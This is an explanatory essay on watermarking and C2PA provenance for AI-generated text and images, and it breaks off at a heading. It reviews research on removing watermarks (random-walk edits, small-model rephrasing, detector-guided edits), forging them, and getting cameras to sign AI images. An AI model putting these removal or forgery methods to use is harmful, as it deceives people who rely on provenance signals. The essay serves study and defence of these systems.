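OpenAI's watermark may be especially sensitive to dilution. It deliberately leaves the model some randomness even once the key is fixed, so that answers to the same prompt can vary. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, work out how much dilution it can withstand as texts become very long. In a text of $n$ tokens, let the share that keeps the watermark be about $n^{-p}$, and let the model's uncertainty, the probability it gives to everything except its favourite token, be about $n^{-q}$. In the basic version of textGrain, detection is possible in the long run only if

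$$p+q<\tfrac12 .$$

For Gumbel-max, an older watermark in which the key fully decides each choice, the condition is the looser $2p+q<1$. The two limits are the same when the model has plenty of choice ($q=0$) but differ on predictable text. With 10,000 tokens and an uncertainty of about 2.5%, roughly 40% of the watermark would have to survive for textGrain and roughly 6% for Gumbel-max. These figures ignore constant factors, so they illustrate the difference and aren't thresholds for a real document.

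A watermark can keep some randomness without this loss. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct a simple alternative that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not. They also propose a better detector than the one in OpenAI's technical report. It works with the same token scores, so in principle a provider could use it to find watermarks in text already published.

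### Tying the watermark to meaning

A paraphrase changes the words but tries to keep the meaning, so semantic watermarks choose the green list using the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact tokens. A separate model turns that text into numbers that represent its meaning, and similar meanings produce similar green lists. *OpenStamp* (2026) explains that a paraphrase therefore tends to produce much the same lists as the original.

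Adding a semantic component seems to help. Han and colleagues report that SynGuard, which combines a semantic watermark with SynthID-Text, improved F1 by an average of 11.1% over SynthID-Text alone. F1 combines the share of marked texts that the detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. It depends on how many marked texts are in the test, so it can't be converted into a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. *OpenStamp* reports that, at a fixed false positive rate of 1%, its semantic design detected more paraphrased text than the rival methods on two open-weight models, and that removing the semantic component made the results worse.

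Even with a stable green list, paraphrasing can remove evidence of the watermark. If a paraphrase replaces "large", which is green, with "big", which is red, the detector loses that piece of evidence. Semantic watermarks also require the provider to run an additional model during both generation and detection, and the watermark can be only as stable as that model's output when the text is reworded. Lists that stay the same across many similar texts are probably easier for an outsider to learn, for the same reason that a fixed green list is. The method also can't work where the model has no choice of words, so code and short factual answers remain difficult to watermark.

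### Who watermarks text now

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. It also released the method publicly (Hugging Face, *Introducing SynthID Text*), so researchers can test it on open-weight models.

Anthropic began watermarking text from its new models in August 2026 and has since extended the watermark to older ones. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 watermarked models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark applies worldwide, including through cloud partners, and users can't turn it off. On six of the older models, it may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Anthropic warns that the watermark can be undetectable in short passages and in text that has been heavily edited, paraphrased, translated or mixed with other text.

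OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on October 5, 2026, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. According to Rijo, OpenAI said that eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU would carry the textGrain watermark within weeks. Developers anywhere can turn it on for selected models, but it is off by default. A person in Paris could therefore get marked text from ChatGPT and unmarked text from an app built on OpenAI's models.

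Mistral, a French AI company, published another method on December 2. Its paper *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is stricter than the 1% OpenAI used. About 190 organisations, including Meta and Microsoft, had signed the European code by August, but signing doesn't show that a company already watermarks its text.

Outsiders know less about these deployed watermarks than about the published methods. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Anthropic has not disclosed how strongly it applies SynthID-Text or whether it turns the watermark off for predictable text. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their text detectors to approved organisations. The 39% rate that Nemecek and colleagues measured at 200 tokens could therefore be well above or below the rate for Claude or Gemini.

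## Is a watermark that cannot be removed possible in principle?

A watermark that can withstand every capable attacker is probably impossible. In 2023, researchers proved that anyone who can recognise good output and make small changes to it can eventually erase any watermark, even one with a secret key. But the proof puts no limit on how long this takes, and in a 2025 experiment on text the method usually failed. Better models have since made that result less reassuring. Watermarks that reliably survive a limited amount of change are still possible in theory.

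### Why a long enough random walk erases the watermark

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark has to survive only a specified set of changes, such as replacing up to a tenth of the words.

This definition is about quality, not meaning. A student who wants to hide that a chatbot wrote an essay can use any other essay that would get the same grade, even if it isn't a paraphrase of the original.

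The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a new version answers the prompt as well as the original did. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes, some of which preserve quality, and that a chain of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other. The attacker doesn't need the secret key, or even to know which watermark the provider uses.

The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality holds up, and repeats. This is a random walk through the good answers, and it works much like shuffling a pack of cards. After enough shuffles, the order of the cards no longer depends on the order at the start. After enough changes, the text no longer depends on what the model first wrote, or on the key that influenced the model's choices. The detector can then flag it only as often as it flags unmarked text. If $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$ is the false positive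 rate and $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the final text still depends on the first one, the attack succeeds with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}})(1-\epsilon_{\text{dist}}).$$

With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a very long walk, that is close to 99.9%. (A simpler version of the theorem guarantees only about half as much, because it covers only marked answers of at least median quality.)

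A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of the good answers to a prompt, so an attacker always has an unmarked good answer to switch to. If a prompt has just one correct answer, the attacker has no alternative, but the provider can't embed a watermark in that answer either.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on real watermarks. On 200-token texts with a green-list watermark, it lowered the average $z$ from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 judged the originals only slightly better. At a threshold of 4, most attacked texts would pass as unmarked. At a threshold of about 1.6, which gives a 5% false positive rate, the detector would still catch roughly half.

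### What the theorem on regenerated images covers

A separate theorem needs no long walk. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, studied attackers who add noise to a marked image and have a generative model rebuild it. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between an original image and its marked copy, $L$ the factor by which the model's internal representation stretches or shrinks that difference, and $\sigma$ the amount of noise. For any detector with a false positive rate of $\epsilon_1$, the share of marked images that it misses is at least

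$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\epsilon_1)-\frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The detector's task is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are $L\Delta/\sigma$ standard deviations apart. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, any detector misses at least 98% of the marked images if $L\Delta=\sigma$, and at least 54% if $L\Delta=3\sigma$. If $L\Delta=6\sigma$, the theorem guarantees only 0.2%, which is no use to an attacker.

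A second theorem covers image quality. If the model can restore a noisy copy of the unmarked image, it can probably restore a noisy copy of the marked one almost as well.

The guarantee is limited because $\Delta$ measures the change across the whole image, while $\sigma$ is the noise on each value. Suppose a watermark changes each colour value in a 512-by-512 image by about 1% of the brightness range. Over 786,432 values, $\Delta$ is almost nine times that range. Without any shrinking ($L=1$), reaching $L\Delta=\sigma$ would take enough noise to destroy the picture. The theorem is therefore useful in practice only when the model's representation shrinks the watermark much more than the picture. In the experiments, regeneration removed more than 99% of three watermarks, but StegaStamp, which alters images more, survived until the noise was heavy.

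The theorem does not cover watermarks that change an image's content or layout. Tree-Ring, for example, alters a diffusion model's starting noise, so the model produces a noticeably different picture than it otherwise would. This makes $\Delta$ so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing. Tree-Ring resisted the attack, though Zhao and colleagues say such watermarks are "somewhat" visible and not a perfect solution.

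Falling outside this theorem doesn't make a watermark strong, because the random-walk argument still applies when the attacker is allowed to finish with a different picture of equal quality. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) proves that its watermark withstands changes that roughly preserve meaning, but the random-walk argument applies to it too. Its detection guarantee also depends on the model having many possible meanings to choose from, and a request to summarise a particular document leaves few.

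### The reply from experiments

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two assumptions of the random-walk proof hold for real text. They attacked three text watermarks, two of which took the text's meaning into account.

Researchers tested whether the walk makes a text independent of its starting point. They took two answers to the same prompt and altered one of them with up to 1,000 word changes or 100 rewrites of the whole document. They then had language models identify which answer the altered text came from. If the walk had run long enough, the models would have done no better than chance, but they chose correctly in all 4,555 tests.

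The judges of quality were also unreliable. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared automated judges with people's opinions of 795 altered texts, and the best judge had an F1 score of 77.4%, which the abstract describes as accuracy. A poor judge lets damage accumulate over hundreds of steps or blocks harmless changes.

On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time. Human reviewers judged many of those texts to be worse than the originals, and counting only the attacks that preserved quality reduced the success rate to 10%.

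The proof may also have a deeper problem. Harel-Canada and colleagues ask how someone could turn *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits without passing through a muddled mixture of the two. If every route between two good texts passes through bad ones, an attacker who insists on quality at every step can't get from one to the other. The researchers concede that larger edits, or brief dips in quality, might get around this.

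The experiment is good evidence that this method of attack is inefficient, but weaker evidence that watermarks are safe. A complete walk guarantees removal, but a text can lose its watermark much earlier, while its plot or an unusual argument may still show where it came from. In the study, every text remained traceable, yet about a quarter of the attacks removed the watermark.

The averages also overstate how well the watermarks resist removal. They give equal weight to 21 pairings of a watermark with a type of edit, while an attacker would use whichever edit worked best. After human review, the most successful edit removed the three watermarks 18%, 23% and 49% of the time, although reviewers saw at most 20 texts per pairing. The detection threshold was also lenient, with a false positive rate of roughly 2%. At 0.1%, more attacks would have succeeded.

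### Have better models weakened the reply?

Models have probably become good enough to remove common text watermarks this way. The best judge in the Sandcastles study was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Harel-Canada and colleagues warned that cheap reasoning models might make judges good enough to sustain an attack. A better model can also change more of the text in one step without spoiling it, so the random walk needs fewer steps and is less likely to get stuck in an isolated group of good texts.

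More recent results suggest that an attacker may not need a walk. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) had a small language model rephrase watermarked answers averaging 360 tokens, without access to the detector. At a detector false positive rate of 0.1%, this removed 70% to 95% of the watermarks, depending on which of the four tested designs was used.

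These figures aren't directly comparable with the 26% from the Sandcastles study. Milis and colleagues used a stricter threshold, which makes removal easier, and measured damage with an automatic similarity score instead of human reviewers. They also didn't test watermarks based on meaning, which should resist rephrasing better. But the watermarks they attacked belong to the same broad family as those large providers now use, and the attack was much simpler than a random walk. The slowness of random walks and the unreliability of their quality judges therefore do little to protect such watermarks. For images, removal rates measured since 2023 had already cast doubt on that protection.

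Zhang and colleagues predicted that progress in AI would favour attackers. For example, suppose a user asks for an essay that also meets an arbitrary mathematical condition, chosen so that only about one of the possible good essays qualifies. A model capable enough to find that essay would have no freedom to vary the text to embed a watermark. They stress that this is only an intuition. Finding such an essay could be extremely hard, even for a very capable model.

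As unmarked models improve, attackers also have less need to remove watermarks, because they can use those models instead. The theorem matters most when the marked model is clearly better than any model the attacker can run, which is why Zhang and colleagues designed their attack to work with weaker models.

### Why a detector open to everyone is harder to protect

The random-walk proof applies even if the detector is secret, but a public detector helps attackers more. How much more depends on how the provider makes it public. The provider can let anyone submit a file and get an answer, as Google does with SynthID, or it can publish the detector itself, which gives everyone white-box access and makes query limits impossible.

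The key that checks a digital signature can be public because it doesn't help anyone create one. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, tried to make image watermarks publicly checkable in the same way. In their design, the provider signs the image's fingerprint and hides the fingerprint and signature in the image as a watermark. Anyone can then extract them, check the signature with a public key, and compare the hidden fingerprint with a new one computed from the image.

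They proved that this works if its components are secure, but they couldn't find a secure enough fingerprint. Two different images must not have matching fingerprints, even when an attacker can inspect the function that computes them. One of the best existing functions scored an AUC of 0.986 at distinguishing altered copies from different images. When an attacker changed each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255, the AUC fell to 0.057. Guessing would score 0.5, so the attacker had usually made the fingerprints of different images more similar than those of copies of the same image.

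The signature is also hard to fit in an image. The shortest standard signature Fairoze and colleagues considered takes 384 bits, while publicly available image watermarks hold at most about 200. The provider could store the signature in a database and hide only a pointer to it in the image, but then nobody could check an image while the database was offline. Even if these problems were solved, the watermark would be guaranteed to survive only ordinary processing. Fairoze and colleagues know of no watermark that resists removal by someone who can inspect its entire detector.

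For text, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues hid a signature in the model's choice of words and proved that nobody without the key can forge it (*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, 2023). But Milis and colleagues point out that the detector works only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives, which makes the watermark easy to lose.

Milis and colleagues also measured how much access to a detector helps someone remove a text watermark. The table gives the range of removal rates across the four designs.

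| Change to the text | No access | Yes-or-no answer | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing all of it | 70–95% | 81–99% | 99.5–100% |
| Replacing 10% of the words | 2–34% | 2–40% | 16–99% |

Attackers mainly learn from a detector's yes-or-no answer when they can stop editing, so they change the text less. Scores for each token are far more useful to them because they show which words carry the watermark. A single overall score is almost as revealing, since attackers can see how much each change moves it. Providers could therefore offer a yes-or-no detector for text at fairly little extra risk, mostly because text watermarks are already so easy to remove. This may not hold for images, where keeping the detector secret could help protect a stronger watermark.

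As a compromise, Milis and colleagues propose using two keys and publishing a detector for only one of them. An attacker guided by the public detector tends to weaken the public half of the watermark more than the private half, and the provider can test for this imbalance. The test caught many attacks that edited individual words. It did little against a careful attacker who rephrased the whole text, but rephrasing already succeeded 81% of the time without a detector.

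### Guarantees that are still possible

The random-walk theorem rules out a guarantee against every capable attacker, but providers can still make removal slow. The attack takes longer the more steps the walk needs, and nobody can calculate that number for real text because there are too many possible versions. One kind of rewriting in the Sandcastles study took 213 seconds per step, so 100 steps would take about six hours for a single text. That would discourage someone with thousands of texts to process, unless a faster method also worked.

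Researchers can also prove that a watermark survives a limited number of changes. Many of these proofs use pseudorandom codes, which are error-correcting codes whose output looks like random bits to anyone without the key. The provider uses those bits to guide the model's output, and the detector can recognise them even if some have changed. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that some of these codes still work when an attacker plans the changes after studying earlier marked outputs, provided a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

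Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, built a scheme that withstands a limited number of substitutions and can recover the original passage. Insertions and deletions are harder to handle because they shift everything that follows. According to *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026), earlier codes that tolerated all three kinds of change either needed a large alphabet, which requires the model to have more freedom in its choice of words, or needed a secret key and relied on a less established assumption.

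Codes also have an absolute limit on the share of changed symbols they can tolerate. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) calculates this limit without assuming that the attacker can judge quality. An attacker who can change slightly more than half of the hidden bits can replace every bit with a random one, which leaves no information about the key. A detector that still flagged the result would have to flag random unmarked strings too. If the code uses $q$ symbols instead of two, the limit is $1-1/q$, or 75% for four symbols. Francati and colleagues also proved that codes can tolerate any smaller share of independent changes.

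Ordinary processing can reach this limit. In one recent image watermark based on a pseudorandom code, cropping and resizing flipped about half of the hidden bits and erased the watermark, though the picture looked intact. Francati and colleagues take this as a sign that robust watermarks are particularly fragile in images. But in Google's test, SynthID-O was detected almost perfectly after geometric changes, which suggests that the problem lies in particular designs. None of the theorems rules out such reliability under ordinary processing, even for a watermark that a determined attacker can remove.

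## Can a surviving signal be false, and does combining signals help?

A provenance signal can survive intact and still be false. Cameras have signed AI-generated pictures as photographs, and anyone can get a real photograph marked as AI-edited by making one small change with an AI tool. Using a watermark alongside a manifest makes lost records easier to recover and can expose contradictions between the two. But a contradiction doesn't show which signal is wrong, and the second signal adds little protection against anything that destroys both.

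### How a camera signed a picture it never took

A signing program computes a digital signature from whatever data it receives. If a camera treats AI-generated data as its own photograph, the signature is as valid as any other.

This happened with the Nikon Z6 III. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that added Content Credentials to the camera, mainly, it said, for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had found, and suspended the service. Horshack had first got the camera to sign a picture from another camera that had no credentials. Within weeks, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he had it sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. He needed a Z6 III with a working certificate,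 but no access to Nikon's systems.

The suspension stopped more cameras from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud service. Later in September, Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance. This applied to genuine photographs as well as fakes, because a validator can't tell which pictures a flawed camera signed properly.

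Revoking a certificate also works only if validators check for revocation. PetaPixel reported that the available tools could check but didn't by default. When Horshack forced the check, his fakes failed validation.

Phones have had similar problems. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) presented an AI-generated image that validated as an unedited photograph from a phone camera app with C2PA's highest security rating.

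Apple announced its own system for signing photographs, Reference Image, in September 2026. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, quotes the company's promise that people will be able to verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw". Even if Apple keeps that promise, someone could photograph a screen showing an AI-generated picture. The signed record would be accurate, but a viewer could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

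The reliability of a signature therefore depends partly on where the signing happens. Young and colleagues consider a well-run data centre the safest place, because its administrators have good reason to protect the keys and the signing program. The owner of a personal computer can usually modify any program on it. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying a key, but it is much less effective at stopping an unauthorised program from using the key. Phones are easier to secure than computers, though Buchanan's result shows that even a highly rated phone app can fail.

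### A formal analysis of C2PA

Nikon's flaw was in one product, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examines the C2PA standard itself, along with several validators and C2PA's programme for certifying products. It includes the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. Researchers doing such an analysis describe mathematically what each party sends and checks, then look for any sequence of events that lets an attacker defeat a stated goal.

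Golaszewski and colleagues assessed C2PA against five goals. C2PA itself claims two of these: validators can detect tampering with a manifest, and they can detect changes to the parts of the file that the manifest's hash covers. The researchers added three that they consider essential: the signing device and the validator should agree on the time-stamp, validators that follow the same rules should reach the same verdict, and a change anywhere in the file should be detectable. They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five.

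C2PA didn't promise to meet the three added goals, so missing them shows only that it offers less than people may assume. Missing the other two is more serious because C2PA doesn't require validators to check for revoked certificates. Someone with a compromised key can therefore sign an altered record and have it accepted. The researchers date Nikon's revocation to November 2025. More than six months later, one certified validator still reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

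C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. The only check it permits is an online query about a particular certificate, which could reveal something about what a person is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a list of all revoked certificates would be more private, but C2PA forbids it.

They also changed the timestamp on a signed image and the GPS location on a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without validators detecting either change. A false date or place is enough to pass off a picture of an old disaster as a new one.

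C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, released in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro also included some. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, are more optimistic, but they are referring to manifests that a provider signs in a secure data centre. A court or newsroom that receives a file from a stranger's camera has much less reason to trust it.

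### Why a forged watermark can do more harm than a missing one

Forging a manifest in someone else's name requires their key or control of a device that signs for them. Forging a watermark requires a way to reproduce the pattern, which is easy with the encoder. Young and colleagues say that transferring a watermark from one item to another without the encoder is difficult but not impossible, especially with help from machine learning. After a transfer, the detector reads a valid identifier that belongs to a different picture.

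Robustness can also produce false attributions. A watermark that survives editing will also survive edits that change the meaning. If someone adds a libellous sentence to a long, harmless passage from a chatbot, the detector may still attribute the whole passage to the chatbot's provider.

Removing a watermark leaves an image with no signal, like most images online. Forging one creates evidence for something untrue. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence appears, by comparing how often AI images and real photographs test as marked. If attackers remove the watermark from a share $\rho$ of AI images and forge it on a share $\phi$ of real photographs, and every AI image started with a watermark, the ratio is

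$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\phi+(1-\phi)\,\mathrm{FPR}} .$$

If a watermark detector has a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 0.1% without any attacks, an AI image is 980 times as likely as a photograph to test as marked. If attackers removed half of the watermarks, the ratio would still be 490. If they instead forged the watermark on 1% of photographs, it would fall to 89.

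A forgery rate of 1% would be extraordinarily high across the whole internet, but it is much more plausible among photographs of police violence or war crimes, which some people have a strong motive to discredit. False results also do the most damage in these cases.

If the watermark carries an account identifier, a forgery can also implicate a particular user. A provider that keeps fingerprints of everything it generates has some protection, because it can check whether the disputed picture resembles any of them. Young and colleagues therefore recommend fingerprints as a cross-check against watermark forgery. A provider that marks billions of items and keeps no such records may have little evidence beyond its own word that a watermark is forged.

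### Making a real photograph look synthetic

An attacker may not have to forge a signal to mislead people. Young and colleagues describe "reversal attacks", which make real content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear real. Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* gives the example of a photograph from a sporting event in which 80% of the crowd is cheering for the home team. Supporters of the away team claim the crowd is fake. Someone then uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to one person in the corner, and the tool correctly marks the new version as AI-edited. Although every signal in the file is accurate, a checker that shows only the word "AI" now supports the false claim that the crowd is fake.

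Young and colleagues recommend that checkers show which part of the picture changed, with a thumbnail of the original if possible. In the crowd example, viewers could then see that the edit had nothing to do with the size of the crowd. A watermark can't hold this much information, so the remedy requires a manifest and platforms that let people see it. The researchers present these attacks as scenarios and didn't test how often viewers are misled or how much the extra detail helps.

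Publishing a signed original also helps if it is easy to find, because anyone can then compare it with the edited version. Young and colleagues suggest that photographers might one day store their manifests in a shared system, where a checker could find the earlier record and its date.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) describes what the researchers call an "Integrity Clash", in which an image's valid manifest records only human editing while its pixels carry an AI watermark. Whoever signs the manifest leaves out the statement that AI made the image, which the researchers say C2PA's specification allows. Both signals then pass their own checks.

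The researchers generated 500 images with an open-weight model and added Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta. They signed one set with a manifest that disclosed the use of AI and another with one that mentioned only editing. To test whether the conflict between the watermark and the misleading manifest would survive everyday handling, they also applied JPEG compression, a 10% crop or a simulated screenshot to watermarked images before signing them with that manifest.

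The detector counted a watermark as present if it read at least 75% of the bits correctly. The lowest score for any watermarked image was 97.3% after compression, 90.2% after cropping and 90.6% after the simulated screenshot, so every watermark remained detectable. The detector flagged none of the 500 unmarked images. The threshold could probably have been lower, since a 65% threshold would flag only about one unmarked image in a million if their bits behaved like coin tosses. The lowest unmarked score, 41%, is about the lowest that coin tosses would produce in 500 tries.

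Nemecek and colleagues then put one image through a public C2PA checker with each of the two manifests. The checker labelled it AI-generated with the honest manifest and human-edited with the misleading one. It also warned that it didn't recognise the signer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. They expect that a certificate from a trusted issuer would remove the warning, but didn't test this.

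Their remedy is to run both checks and compare the results. The comparison sorts each image into one of the states in the table below. The last column gives other explanations for the same result.

| Manifest | AI watermark | Label in the study | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | Verified synthetic | A real photograph with a trivial AI edit |
| Valid, no mention of AI | Found | Authenticated fake | A real photograph with a forged watermark |
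| Valid, no mention of AI | Not found | Authenticated content | An AI image that never had a watermark or lost it |
| Missing or invalid | Found | Fragile provenance | A real photograph with a forged watermark |
| Missing or invalid | Not found | Silent zone | Almost anything |

The cross-check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with misleading manifests. But once the detector had read every watermark correctly, the check only had to follow the table to sort the images. The test also included no real photographs or forged watermarks, so it couldn't show whether the check wrongly labels genuine pictures as fake.

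The conflict also depends on the order of the steps. The researchers processed the images before signing them, so the manifests were still intact when they ran the check. If a platform recompressed an image after signing, the misleading manifest would be invalid or missing, and only the watermark would remain, with nothing to conflict with it.

The cross-check is still worth adopting, because a checker that finds a conflict can at least withhold a reassuring verdict. It should report the conflict without calling the image a fake, since it has no evidence about which signal is wrong. Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that editing programs look for an existing watermark before signing. That would catch many accidental omissions, but the program would need access to the right detector, and many companies keep their detectors private. If the watermark is gone, only the misleading manifest remains,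 which the researchers consider arguably more dangerous than the conflict.

### How soft binding recovers a lost manifest

With a watermark, soft binding works as follows.

1. The provider adds a watermark containing an identifier. It then hashes the marked picture, signs a manifest that includes the hash, and saves a copy in an online database called a manifest store.
2. A platform strips the manifest from the uploaded file, but the watermark stays in the pixels.
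3. A checker finds no manifest, so it runs the watermark decoder and reads the identifier.
4. The checker uses the identifier to look up the saved manifest.
5. It checks the manifest's signature and compares the hash in the manifest with a new hash of the picture.

The checker can also use the picture's fingerprint, instead of a watermark, to find the manifest. The NSA and its partner agencies call a manifest backed up by both a watermark and a fingerprint Durable Content Credentials.

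If the hashes match, the checker has recovered the record for this exact picture. But if the platform also recompressed the picture, the hashes won't match, even though the watermark led to the right manifest. In that case, the checker has probably found the record of an earlier version.

A forged watermark or a decoding error can produce an identifier that belongs to another picture. The hash comparison then fails, just as it does after ordinary recompression, so the checker or a person has to compare the picture with a stored thumbnail or fingerprint to tell which happened. Young and colleagues want people to review fingerprint matches, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint and a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

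Long identifiers make accidental mismatches rare. If a store holds $N$ manifests under random $b$-bit identifiers, a misread identifier matches someone else's record with a probability of about $N/2^b$. With ten billion records, that is roughly 1% for 40 bits and one in two billion for 64 bits, so a misread 64-bit identifier almost always matches no record. Long identifiers don't prevent forgery, because a forger can copy one that is already in use.

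If the store is offline, the checker can still detect the watermark but can't retrieve the manifest. Young and colleagues warn that an attacker might overload a checking service just before spreading time-sensitive disinformation. A checker should therefore distinguish an unavailable store from a missing record, because only a missing record is evidence about the picture. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024) pointed out that C2PA supported references to stored assets but had no binding rule for using them when validation fails. Without such a rule, two checkers could handle the same failure differently.

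### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues examined what a checker should conclude from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They assumed that the provider generates and signs the content in a secure data centre and keeps linked databases for all three. They considered three possible results for the manifest (a matching hash, a mismatched hash or no manifest) and five each for the watermark and the fingerprint, including a missing record and an unreachable service. They listed 60 combinations of these results and gave 20 of them a high-confidence rating.

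| Manifest attached to the file | Combinations | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present, hash matches | 16 | 16 |
| Present, hash doesn't match | 22 | 2 |
| Not present | 22 | 2 |

In 16 of the 20 high-confidence combinations, the attached manifest is enough by itself. In the other four, the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the picture. Every high-confidence result therefore depends on an exact hash match, and no combination of watermark and fingerprint can replace that match.

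Some combinations are much more common than others, so these figures don't mean that checks succeed a third of the time. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no manifest, no readable watermark and no fingerprint match until C2PA is more widespread.

Requiring an exact match prevents a forged watermark from producing a high-confidence result by pointing to another picture's manifest, because the hashes won't match. But a picture that a platform has recompressed gets a low rating even if its watermark is intact. The researchers suggest that public tools consider displaying only high-confidence results and leave the others to investigators. Under that policy, the public wouldn't see many of the results from watermarks that survive ordinary processing.

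That seems too strict for the simpler question of whether an AI system was involved. A watermark detected at a false positive rate of 0.1% is good evidence that one was, even when nobody can show the file is unchanged. Displaying such a result would be reasonable if the wording makes clear that it doesn't establish how much of the picture is synthetic.

The study's procedure can also miss an Integrity Clash. If the attached manifest is valid and its hash matches, the checker stops without checking the watermark. This is sensible when a trustworthy provider signs its own output in a data centre, as the study assumes. But when the manifest comes from an editing program or a camera, stopping there would let a misleading record through, so the checker should look for a watermark even after the manifest passes.

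### When one event destroys both layers

A second layer helps most when the two fail for different reasons. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the shares of images on which each layer fails, and let $r$ be the correlation between the failures, where 0 means that they are unrelated. The share of images that lose both is

$$P(\text{both fail})=f_1f_2+r\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)} .$$

Suppose each of two layers fails on 20% of images. If the failures are independent, both layers fail on 4% of images. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 12%. If the layers always fail on the same images, both fail on 20%, and the second layer doesn't help. In that last case, multiplying the two failure rates would understate the combined failure rate by a factor of five.

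Manifests and watermarks work well together in ordinary processing, because a screenshot or an upload often destroys the manifest while a good watermark usually survives. This is the best argument for the European code's general requirement to use both.

AI regeneration is different because it produces a new file without the old manifest and can also erase the watermark. The image may therefore lose both layers, even if each does well in tests of cropping and compression. The stored manifest may still exist, but the checker no longer has an identifier to look it up.

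A fingerprint is more likely to work after an image is redrawn because it describes how the picture looks. If the redrawn version closely resembles the original, its fingerprint may still match one in the provider's database. A heavy edit could prevent a match, and any match needs human review. Fingerprints and soft-binding watermarks both depend on online records, so if one company runs the databases for both, a single outage can make both kinds of recovery fail.

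The way a checker combines signals affects how easily it can be fooled as well as how many AI images it recognises. Suppose manifests survive on 20% of AI images and watermarks on 95%, independently of each other. A checker that accepts either signal would recognise 96% of the images, but someone who wants to frame a real photograph as AI-generated would only have to fake the easier signal. A checker that requires both would be harder to fool but would recognise only 19% of the images.

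## When a signal survives, does anyone read it?

Signals that survive often go unread. In a test from September 2026, four large platforms labelled 61% of AI-generated uploads, and most of the ones they missed carried a machine-readable signal when uploaded. Fact-checkers can look for signals themselves, but most AI companies' detectors recognise only the company's own output, and some companies have no public detector. Platforms also have reason to be cautious about labelling, because AI labels have appeared on real photographs.

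### What an upload test measures

The usual way to test a platform is to post AI-generated pictures and videos and see which ones get a label. For a signal to produce a label, the generator has to mark the file, the mark has to survive until the platform checks for it, and the platform has to read it and display the result. If $m$, $s$, $r$ and $d$ are the shares of files that pass each of these steps after passing the earlier ones, then

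$$P(\text{label})=m\,s\,r\,d .$$

If every step works 90% of the time, 66% of the posts get a label. A platform that read and displayed every mark would also score 66% if about a third of the test files had never been marked, so the score alone can't show whether the generator or the platform needs fixing.

### Indicator's two audits

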